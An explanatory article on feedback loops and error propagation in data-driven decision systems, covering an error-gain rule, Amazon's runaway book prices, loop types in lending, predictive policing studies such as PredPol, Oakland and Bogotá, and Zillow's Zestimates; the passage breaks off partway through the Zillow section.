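# Feedback loops in data-driven decision systems: how outputs become inputs and how errors spread

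## How one system's output becomes another's input

In a data-driven decision system, an organisation collects records, processes them with a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI system, and acts on the result. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to rank patients by risk, police forces to plan patrols and benefit offices to look for overpayments. The result often affects more than the decision it was meant for. For example, another office may act on a score it finds in a file, and next year's model may be trained on what that office did. If the score was wrong, later decisions can repeat the error, enlarge it, hide it or correct it. *Error propagation* is the passing of a wrong output into later data or decisions. A *feedback loop* occurs when a system's output affects its own later inputs.

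### Inputs, processes and outputs

Introductory courses in programming and systems analysis usually begin with the input-process-output model, which divides any process into what comes in from outside, the work done on it, and what goes out. A payroll program, for example, takes in hours and rates of pay, multiplies and adds, and produces payslips. In 1964 the psychologist Joseph McGrath applied the model to teams. The inputs were the members' skills and the organisation around them, the process was how they worked together, and the outcome was how well they performed.

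The old saying that goes with the model is "garbage in, garbage out." Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in nineteenth-century Britain, knew the problem long before the phrase existed. In a passage from his memoirs, quoted by the University of St Andrews, members of Parliament ask whether his machine will give right answers if wrong figures go in, and he cannot understand the confusion behind the question. Atlas Obscura, in *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?*, found the phrase in a newspaper from Hammond, Indiana, dated 10 November 1957, as slang among US Army mathematicians.

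McGrath's input-process-output model and the saying "garbage in, garbage out" both describe a single pass, in which a wrong figure produces a wrong answer. Neither covers an answer that later becomes an input. Researchers who study teams noticed this gap in McGrath's model. *Team Effectiveness 1997-2007* (Mathieu, Maynard and colleagues, 2008) reports critics' objection that a one-way sequence neglects time. A team that has just failed starts its next task in a different state than it started the last one. In 2005, Ilgen and colleagues responded with a version that adds a second "input" after the output. Mathieu and colleagues also expect feedback to vary in strength, with results changing a team's morale and working habits readily and its membership or structure more slowly.

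### Chains and loops

In a *chain*, one system's output is the next system's input and nothing returns to the start. For example, a clerk at a mail-order shop mistypes a house number, the customer database passes the address to a mailing list, a printer turns the list into labels, and the catalogue is delivered next door. In *A Framework for Analysis of Data Quality Research*, Wang, Storey and Firth (1994) compared such arrangements to manufacturing, where one plant's product is another plant's raw material. Unlike raw material, data are not used up, so a single wrong address can spoil any number of mailings. The paper adds that practitioners find it more worthwhile to repair the process that produced a faulty record than to repair the record.

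An error can change in size and form as it passes from one system to the next. Suppose a clerk enters an income of 30,000 as 3,000. The error lowers an average over a thousand customers by 27, but under a rule that refuses credit to anyone with an income below 20,000, it causes the customer to be refused. If the clerk had typed 33,000 instead, the error would not have affected the credit decision. In *Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems*, Ballou and Pazer (1985) developed a general method for calculating such effects. They start from a diagram of how data flow through an organisation, describe the errors in the inputs and those added by processing, and trace both through the intermediate results to the final ones. A manager can then compare how different checks would change the final error. The method also covers bad processing of good data,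 which "garbage in, garbage out" leaves aside.

A thermostat forms a loop because it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on and the room recovers. But the loop corrects only what its sensor registers. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the heating will keep the room two degrees too warm all winter. The mail-order chain becomes a loop when the neighbour sends the catalogue back and the clerk corrects the address. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which applies the mathematics of changing systems to machine learning, uses the engineering terms "open-loop" for a chain and "closed-loop" for a system with a return path.

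### Gain and the error rule

What becomes of an error in a loop depends largely on the *gain*, the fraction of the error that comes back after one turn. A one-line rule covers the simplest case:

e(next) = g × e(now) + u

Here e(now) is the error in the current cycle, g is the gain, and u is the new error each cycle adds. In a chain, g = 0, so each batch has only its own error and none from earlier batches.

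Suppose a loop starts with no error, adds an error of u = 10 each cycle, and carries over a fraction g = 0.8 of the existing error. The error after each of the first five cycles is 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 and 33.6, and after ten cycles it is about 44.6. The increases shrink as the error approaches the level at which the loop removes as much error per cycle as it adds. At that level e = 0.8e + 10, so e = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. With a gain below 1, a one-off mistake fades, but a small mistake that recurs every cycle grows, in this example to five times its original size. The level at which the error settles rises steeply as the gain nears 1, reaching 100 at a gain of 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99.

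With a gain above 1, the error never settles. At g = 1.27, an error of 10 grows to 12.7, then 16.1, then 20.5, and reaches about 109 after ten cycles, even if no fresh error enters. If every cycle also adds another 10, it reaches about 476. The advice "garbage in, garbage out" is about u. Better data reduce u but not g, so at this gain they only delay the point at which the error becomes large.

The rule is a first approximation, because in practice gains vary from cycle to cycle and errors may return after long, uneven delays, though it fitted one famous case almost perfectly.

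### A book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. The book was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes daily observations of two sellers' prices for the same book. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. On the first day, bordeebook's price was roughly $2.2 million. Ten cycles multiply that by 10.8, giving about $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. From an ordinary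 price of $135, the same loop would take about 51 cycles to reach that peak, or about seven weeks at one cycle a day.

Each rule made some commercial sense alone. The seller profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and needed the margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Each program used the rival's actual price and calculated its own correctly. The fault lay in the product of the two multipliers, which appeared in neither program, so inspecting only one program would not have revealed it.

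On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook, using the same multiplier as before, reset its own to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed the problem. The reset removed the accumulated error but did not change the multipliers that had caused it. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011), a post on a scholarly publishing blog, reported that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April. To make the loop fade, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27 per cent to less than 0.17 per cent, which would have defeated the purpose of the markup. A price ceiling would have been the practical remedy, but Eisen notes that neither program had such a sanity check.

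### Five ways back into a decision system

Prices returned to the two sellers' programs by a single path, but a system that makes predictions about people usually has more than one. Pagan and colleagues sorted these paths by the part of the system that a decision changes, and checked their scheme against 27 papers on the subject. They identified five loops, each of which can be illustrated with an example from lending.

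A bank might use a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rule from past cases, to assess loan applicants. The model takes an applicant's credit score and other measured characteristics, known as *features*, and estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank uses this estimate to decide whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge. Later it *retrains* the model, which means fitting it again on newer data. The *label*, the recorded outcome from which the model learns, is whether each borrower repaid.

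Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application, and neither she nor the friends who hear about it apply again. The decision has changed who enters the system, which is known as the *sampling loop*. The refusal also changes the training data, because the bank never finds out whether she would have repaid, and the next model learns only from people the last one approved. Pagan and colleagues call this the *ML model loop*. It arises from *selective observation*, the recording of outcomes only where an earlier decision caused someone to look, a weakness also found in police records.

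Suppose a bank approves a loan, and the borrower uses it to buy a van, takes on more work and becomes better able to repay. This is an *individual loop*, because the decision has changed the person. Her credit score also rises with each repayment, or falls if she defaults, and the next lender's model uses the new score as an input. This is a *feature loop*, and it can occur even if her actual ability to repay has not changed.

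In the remaining case, the bank approves her loan on bad terms. The model overestimates her risk, the bank charges more interest to cover it, and the higher payments push her into default. If the bank then retrains the model on the outcome its own decision changed, the *outcome loop* closes, and the mistaken estimate enters the data as a correct one. Such an estimate is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that leads to actions that make it come true.

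The remedy depends on which loop is at work. If a borrower's score understates her ability to repay, a better measurement will help. If years of refusals have in fact made her poorer, the score is accurate, and cleaning the data will not undo the harm. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction between kinds of bias. Sampling and ML model loops affect *representation bias*, in which the data no longer resemble the population. Feature and outcome loops affect *measurement bias*, in which the records misstate what they are meant to measure. Individual loops affect *historical bias*, in which the data accurately describe a world shaped by earlier unfair decisions.

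Applicants can also exploit a feedback loop deliberately. Someone who opens several credit lines to raise a credit score changes the feature the model uses but not their ability to repay. Several loops may run at once, so a lender who sees defaults rise in one district may have trouble telling which loop is responsible. Baumann (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at only one moment and so miss a small bias that grows from round to round.

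### Two simulated loops

Pagan and colleagues tested the loops on an imaginary online platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend, such as a video. Each user has a true level of interest in the item between 0 and 1. The platform uses a model to estimate the chance of a click from the user's past clicks, and shows the item if the estimate exceeds 0.5. After each round, the platform retrains the model on the new results.

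The sampling-loop simulation started with 496 users in the first group and 504 in the second, with average interest in the video of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Users left if the platform did not show them the video, and a newcomer replaced each one. The chance that the newcomer belonged to a given group equalled that group's current share of the platform, on the assumption that people join where they find others like themselves. After 10,000 steps the second group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed at that size. It shrank because of the departures combined with the replacement rule, since each loss made the next newcomer slightly less likely to come from that group. Measurement error played no part, because the features contained none and the second group's members really were less interested in the video.

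In the feature loop, by contrast, the bias shrank. Both groups now had the same average interest, 0.5, but the platform's initial record understated the second group's interest by 0.2. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, so the faulty starting value counted for less and less. After 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. In the error rule, u was zero and g was below 1.

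These results differ because of the rules the researchers chose, and those rules are debatable. Real users do not all leave after one missed recommendation, and real clicks are an unreliable guide to interest. The figures therefore have no value as measurements of any actual platform, but the second simulation is enough to show that feedback does not always make bias worse.

### "Positive" and "negative" feedback

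Engineers call a feedback loop positive, or *reinforcing*, when it enlarges a disturbance, and negative, or *balancing*, when it reduces one. In everyday speech, positive feedback means praise, and some research uses the terms in this everyday sense of good and bad. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that describes a "negative feedback loop" in which prison cuts people off from finance and so leads to more reoffending. In the engineering sense, that loop is positive. Reinforcing loops can also be beneficial, as when a borrower repays a loan, earns a better score, gets a cheaper loan and repays that one more easily. The thermostat with the faulty thermometer is a balancing loop, but it holds the room at the wrong temperature.

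A reinforcing loop also does not have to grow without limit. With g = 0.8 and u = 10, the loop enlarged the disturbance fivefold and then stopped. The error rule is linear, meaning that its response is proportional to its input, and it settles for every gain between 0 and 1. Pagan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that positive feedback is guaranteed to cause instability in linear systems. Their statement does hold where the old error remains in full and feedback is added to it, as interest is added to an unpaid debt, because even weak feedback then makes each error larger than the last.

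A reinforcing loop whose gain starts above 1 can also stop when it reaches a limit. A credit score has a maximum, for example, and a group of 504 users cannot lose more than 504 members. Engineers call this saturation, and some deliberately build it into amplifiers. Even a model that its owners repeatedly retrain on data it has influenced will stabilize under certain conditions.

Balancing loops can be unstable. Their gain in the error rule is negative, so an error in one direction leads to a correction in the other. At g = −0.5 and u = 10, the error runs 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settles near 6.7, lower than it would be without the loop. At g = −1.2, each correction is larger than the error it responds to, and the error runs 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9, with widening swings. People overcorrect in the same way in an unfamiliar shower when they turn the tap too far towards hot and then too far towards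 cold.

Pagan and colleagues ask whether a system reaches a stable state and whether that state is desirable. Their simulation of the outcome loop began with an accurate model. A recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20 per cent, and not getting one lowered it by the same amount. The model then retrained on the resulting clicks. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates of users' interest had stabilised at roughly 0.2 too high for the more interested group and 0.2 too low for the other.

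## Predictive policing: records made where the police are sent

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen, or who will be involved, so that the police can act beforehand. In a place-based system, a program ranks small areas of a city by expected crime each day, commanders send patrols to the areas at the top, and officers log the offences they come across there. The program then counts those offences in its next forecast. Officers log nothing in streets they aren't sent to, so the record depends on where the police patrolled as well as where crime happened. This is selective observation, as in the bank's loan records, except that the police also hear about some crimes from the public.

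### Discovered and reported crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish *discovered* incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police. A household can report a burglary whether or not a patrol car was nearby. Almost nobody reports their own drug use, so drug offences enter the record mainly through police activity. Across all kinds of crime, however, victims and witnesses account for about 80 per cent of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6 per cent, according to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

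### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol, the best-known forecasting program, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to a 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and later took the name Geolitica. It divides a city into boxes about 500 feet (150 metres) square and forecasts each box's crime with a formula from earthquake research:

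λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of incidents in the box on day t, and μ is the box's background rate. The sum runs over all earlier incidents in the box, at times tᵢ. The model assumes that each incident sets off θ more on average, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks, because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded and gang attacks provoke retaliation. ω determines how fast this effect fades. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a burglary logged yesterday adds about 0.027 to today's expected rate, and one logged 30 days ago adds about 0.0015.

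The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, which PredPol's founders presented as a protection against racial profiling. But the formula doesn't account for how much officers patrol each box. Ten incidents logged during 200 hours of patrol in one box raise the forecast as much as ten logged during 5 hours in another.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tried the formula on Oakland, California, where they could compare police records with an estimate of crime that didn't come from the police. They combined a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West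 Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. National survey rates may not fit Oakland exactly, and some people conceal drug use from surveys, but Lum and Isaac argue that people have much stronger reasons to conceal it from the police.

They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the map. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The simulation did not yet include feedback, so the forecasts only passed on an imbalance already in the records.

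To simulate the feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers in flagged squares would observe 20 per cent more crime, and added the extra incidents to the next day's input. The forecast rate in the flagged squares then rose further above the rate elsewhere than it did in a run without the extra incidents. The strength of the feedback depends on the assumed 20 per cent. The simulation shows how extra discoveries would distort later forecasts, but it does not measure how many extra discoveries real patrols make.

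PredPol responded that it did not forecast drug crime at all. MacDonald, speaking for the company in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, explained that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Critics of Lum and Isaac's study had also objected that it used arrests, while PredPol learns from crime reports. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the objection, but a drug offence usually appears in crime reports because an officer found it. PredPol's explanation accepts that enforcement can feed back into forecasts and denies only that this happens with the data it uses. The dispute is therefore about how much officer-discovered crime the data can include before the forecasts go wrong.

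### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing in a case small enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. The officer discovers a crime with probability a in A and b in B, and after each discovery adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls, x, is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

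A new red ball appears with probability ax, and a new black one with probability b(1 − x). The red share of the new balls is therefore

ax / (ax + b(1 − x))

If the two areas have equal crime, a and b cancel and the expression equals x. New records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so the estimate has no tendency to move towards the correct value of one half. In the error rule, the gain is 1. The share varies by chance while the urn holds few balls, then settles. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the share ends within about three percentage points of 62 per cent in most runs, however long the officer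 patrols.

If the crime rates differ, the estimate keeps moving toward the area with more crime. Suppose a is 10 per cent and b is 11 per cent. When the officer divides the days evenly, B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new records, which is its true share of the crime. The officer then visits B on 52.4 per cent of days, and B supplies 54.8 per cent of the new records. The higher crime rate counts twice, in how often the officer goes to B and in how much the officer finds there. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so in the long run all patrols go to B.

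The theorem gives the long-run outcome but not how quickly it is reached. If no ball leaves the urn, and chance fluctuations are small, B's record grows in proportion to A's record raised to the power 1.1. From an even start, B would receive two-thirds of the patrols only after A's record had grown about a thousandfold. The shift is much faster if old records expire, because each new ball then changes the share more. PredPol uses a limited window of past data, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day.

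A simulation used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data to compare the two districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Survey estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so a force that patrolled in proportion to crime would send 56.7 per cent of its officers to the busier district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send all of them there. The same district also ended up with all the patrols when it was paired with a randomly chosen district that had only 7 recorded incidents, though the survey estimates implied that the second district had 39 per cent of the pair's drug crime.

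### What reported crime changes

Reports from residents arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. Let w be the weight that the record gives to discovered crime and 1 − w the weight it gives to reported crime, and suppose that residents report crime at its true rate. The red share of the new balls becomes

a(wx + 1 − w) / [a(wx + 1 − w) + b(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)]

and the estimate settles where this equals x. Suppose patrols go to A on 90 per cent of days although the areas have equal crime. With discovered crime alone, 90 per cent of the new records come from A. With equal weights the figure is 63 per cent, so only a third of the excess returns, and the estimate drifts back to one half.

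When crime rates differ, the estimate still overshoots, because the higher crime rate still enters the discovered part of the record twice. With equal weights on discovered and reported crime, and crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B's share settles at 53.6 per cent, against a true share of 52.4. For Oakland's two busiest districts, the equation gives 59.9 per cent, against a true 56.7. If discovered crime has a weight of only 6 per cent, similar to the police's own share of reported crimes, the Oakland result is 56.9 per cent, close to the true figure.

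PredPol's defence is therefore good for burglary, provided that residents report it at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues stress, however, that the distortion grows with the difference in crime rates between areas, and a forecast is useful when that difference is large. In their simulations, PredPol seemed susceptible to runaway feedback even when many incidents were reported.

### The filtering repair

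*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* proposes discarding discovered incidents at random, with a probability equal to the chance that police were sent to that area. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and the police spend 90 per cent of their time in A and 10 per cent in B. They log 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter drops each record from A with a probability of 90 per cent and each record from B with a probability of 10 per cent, which leaves about 9 from each. In the paper's urn model, red balls represent A and black balls represent B. The share of red balls, x, is the chance of a patrol in A, and a and b are the rates at which patrols discover crime in the two areas. With the filter, a new red ball is added with probability ax(1 − x) and a new black one with probability b(1 − x)x. The common factor x(1 − x) cancels, so the new balls arrive in the true proportion of a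 to b.

When the record also contains reported crime, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. The filter works on the input, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. In the simulations, it brought the urn to the correct shares. Unfiltered PredPol forecasts varied wildly between 300 one-year runs, while filtered ones fluctuated around the correct ratio, though still with considerable noise. The filter discards data, including 82 of the 100 records in the example. A department could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a patrol.

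The repair depends on assumptions that real policing often breaks. Officers must discover crime at the same rate per visit wherever the true rate is the same. If officers in A stop twice as many people and log 180 incidents instead of 90, the filter keeps 18 incidents from A and 9 from the other area, so A appears to have twice as much crime. Crime must also not change in response to patrols, and each area must have a known, nonzero chance of being visited. The officer in the model chooses areas at random, but a department that sends patrols only to the top-ranked boxes may never visit the others, and the filter cannot supply the missing records. With hundreds of boxes, the chance of visiting each one also becomes very small, a problem that Ensign and colleagues leave unsolved. They add that the repair may fail if reported and discovered incidents do not follow true crime rates.

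### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day, the map was chosen at random from two versions, one made by an algorithm and one by a police analyst, and officers did not know which they had. After exclusions, the trial covered 510 division-days. The forecasts were for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and used crimes reported by the public.

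The ethnic make-up of arrests barely differed between analyst days and algorithm days. Black and Latino people made up 80 per cent of the arrests counted in Foothill and 72 per cent in North Hollywood on both. In Southwest they made up 96 per cent on analyst days and 97 per cent on algorithm days. Differences this large would arise by chance about 70 per cent of the time if the maps had no effect. The total number of arrests in each division also changed little.

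Across the three divisions, police made 326 arrests inside the boxes on days when the algorithm chose them and 169 on days when analysts did. The algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes, so Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests per crime.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
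|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The researchers scaled North Hollywood's algorithm days to match the number of analyst days.) Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that, on a given day, the software did not lead to more ethnically skewed arrests than the analysts' judgement. It is weaker evidence about a feedback loop. Only about 6 per cent of arrests on algorithm days took place in the boxes, so even a marked change there would barely affect a division's totals, and the counts inside the boxes were small. The trial compared the software with analysts' choices, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended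 without an arrest.

Random assignment by day also kept the trial from measuring whether patrols would concentrate over several years. A loop builds up over months, but both kinds of day drew on the same police records, so any distortion from an algorithm day would also have been in the records the analysts used the next morning. Nor did the trial test a system that learns from arrests or drug offences, for which Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted."

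The authors also had an interest in the result. The Markup (2021), a non-profit newsroom, describes the study as research by PredPol's founders, and the R Street Institute reports that an earlier paper on the same experiment had several authors with a financial stake in the company. Random assignment protects the comparison itself, but independent researchers have more reason to run a test that might show long-term concentration.

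The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed PredPol's actual forecasts and found that the software was more likely to forecast crime in poorer areas and in those with more Black and Latino residents. The reporters could not establish whether officers had followed the forecasts or whether any particular stop or arrest resulted from them, so the skewed forecasts alone do not show that a feedback loop was running.

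Patrols may also add very little to the record. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of forecast hot spots produced 4 arrests. Serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones. If patrols deter crime without many arrests, the loop may even be balancing, because fewer incidents in a box lower its next forecast.

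### Under-reporting in Bogotá

A forecast that uses only victims' reports avoids the feedback loop caused by crimes police discover themselves, but people do not report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues studied these differences with a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime in 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share of respondents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

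Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18 per cent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 2.3 reported victims per 100 residents. Kennedy had fewer victims, 13 per cent, but a reporting rate of 28 per cent, which gives about 3.6. Police who saw only the reports would conclude that Kennedy was more dangerous.

The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then trained a model much like PredPol's, once on all crimes and once on only the reported ones, and each day picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts. The model trained on all crimes placed about the right number of hot spots in each district, while the one trained on reported crimes placed 20.4 per cent of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy. On average, a square in Rafael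 Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a square in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, so the errors came mainly from the data.

Akpinar and colleagues tried correcting each forecast by dividing it by the district's reporting rate, using the exact rates, which a real police force would not have. This restored roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts but often chose the wrong squares within them, because the correction multiplies the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. Choosing the right squares would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method that needs less data. It compares an area's reporting profile with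 those of similar areas and picks out the ones that differ, though a difference alone does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, because its patrols do not affect the crimes on record. Better records from Usaquén would help, but the filter from the urn model would not, because it corrects for the effect of patrols rather than for unreported crime. The direction of the error also varies between places. In American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which victim and offender were both Black, against 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations. In any given city, it could therefore be wrong to assume that Black neighbourhoods always under-report crime, or that victims' reports are neutral.

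### Baltimore over 300 days

Long before police had forecasting software, they chose hot spots, usually from maps of recent crime, which use the same records as the software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime data to compare PredPol's formula with two hot spot maps, one covering the past month and the other at least a year. Each map spreads every past incident into a small smooth mound and adds the mounds up, so the highest points show where crime is densest.

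The simulation placed officers for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. One officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, two officers had a 75 per cent chance between them, and so on. The next day's forecast left out crimes that nobody detected or reported. The researchers ran the simulation under eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crimes that residents reported (none or 40 per cent) and the records used (all crimes or aggravated assaults only).

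PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its distribution of police among neighbourhoods became more unequal over the 300 days in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. PredPol therefore started fairer but became less fair more quickly, and by the last day the longer map was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the ranking might reverse in a longer run. The longer map changed slowly, which fits the urn model, because a day's new discoveries count for less in a large stock of old records.

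The bias did not always fall on Black neighbourhoods. PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods with aggravated assaults only, but with all crimes they moved towards White neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton in most settings. In the runs where the racial gap narrowed, police had first concentrated on one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's, so the gap could have reopened in the opposite direction.

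The simulation treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, applies a single reporting rate to every neighbourhood despite the differences in Bogotá, and assumes that patrols deter nobody. These simplifications matter, so the simulation is mainly useful for comparing methods under equal conditions. A city that drops forecasting software and returns to hot spot maps still has the feedback loop.

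The limited number of officers may produce hot spots by itself. Semsar and colleagues discuss a 2022 simulation in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random over a map and sent police to the ten regions that PredPol ranked highest. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Chapman's team attributed the hot spots to the model. Semsar and colleagues reply that if police can cover only ten regions, ten regions will receive extra attention even when the regions are tied in the ranking.

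### Forces that have dropped or kept the tools

Several American police forces had given up predictive policing by 2026, according to the R Street Institute. Los Angeles ended LASER, a program that singled out individuals, in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, which had repeatedly sent deputies to visit people an algorithm had flagged, agreed in 2024 to end its program permanently and paid $105,000 to four residents.

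Chicago closed its Strategic Subject List in 2019. The list scored residents on their chance of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim, and Lum and Isaac report that arrest data were among its inputs. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated an early version and found that people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. If police attention led to the extra arrests, and those arrests then raised people's scores, the list had a feedback loop. But RAND found only an association, and people on the list may have faced a higher risk of arrest anyway. The city's inspector general objected to unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on access.

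Other forces have kept place-based forecasting under different names. SoundThinking, a company known for its gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's clients and sells ResourceRouter, which identifies high-risk areas for each shift. In SoundThinking's *PlateRanger and CrimeTracer Integration*, police from South Bend, Indiana, and Worcester discuss using ResourceRouter on patrol. The company says in *Predictive Policing Alternatives* that ResourceRouter avoids the biases of older systems because it combines crime incidents with other data. Whether it does depends on how many of those incidents officers found on patrol and how evenly residents report the rest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has marketed its Gotham platform to police by saying it can pinpoint likely crime locations, according to Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026).

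Federal agencies also use forecasts about people. A September 2026 Techdirt post quotes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units judge their leads by what police find in searches, they will have results only for the drivers police stopped.

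## Zillow's house-price estimates

Zillow, the leading property website in the United States, publishes an estimate of each home's sale price, called a Zestimate. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the estimates cover more than 110 million homes and change several times a week. A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, calculates them from tax records, each home's size and features, past sales and, once an owner lists the home for sale, the asking price.

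A Zestimate can influence a home's sale price, because buyers and sellers see it before they agree on a price. It can therefore create an outcome loop, like the loan whose high interest rate caused the default, whereas police forecasts influence which crimes enter the record. Suppose a home would otherwise sell for $400,000 and the Zestimate is $420,000. The seller may ask for more, the buyer may accept paying more, and the home may sell for $403,000. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, where people's judgement shifts towards a number they saw first. Zillow's model then uses the $403,000 as a label, which raises its estimates for similar homes nearby, so part of the original error has returned as data.

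Zillow denies that the Zestimate influences asking prices and says it is intended "to track the market, not drive it." Two research teams have tested this claim using Zillow's published figures.

### How prices respond to the estimate

Comparing Zestimates with sale prices reveals little about whether Zestimates affect prices, because a good location raises both. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, avoided this problem by studying Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019, which suddenly changed most Zestimates although the homes had not changed. If an update gives more weight to a second bathroom, for instance, the Zestimate of every two-bathroom home rises overnight. They assumed that buyers and sellers did not change how they valued bathrooms in the same way at the same moment, so a matching jump in prices must have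 come from the Zestimate.

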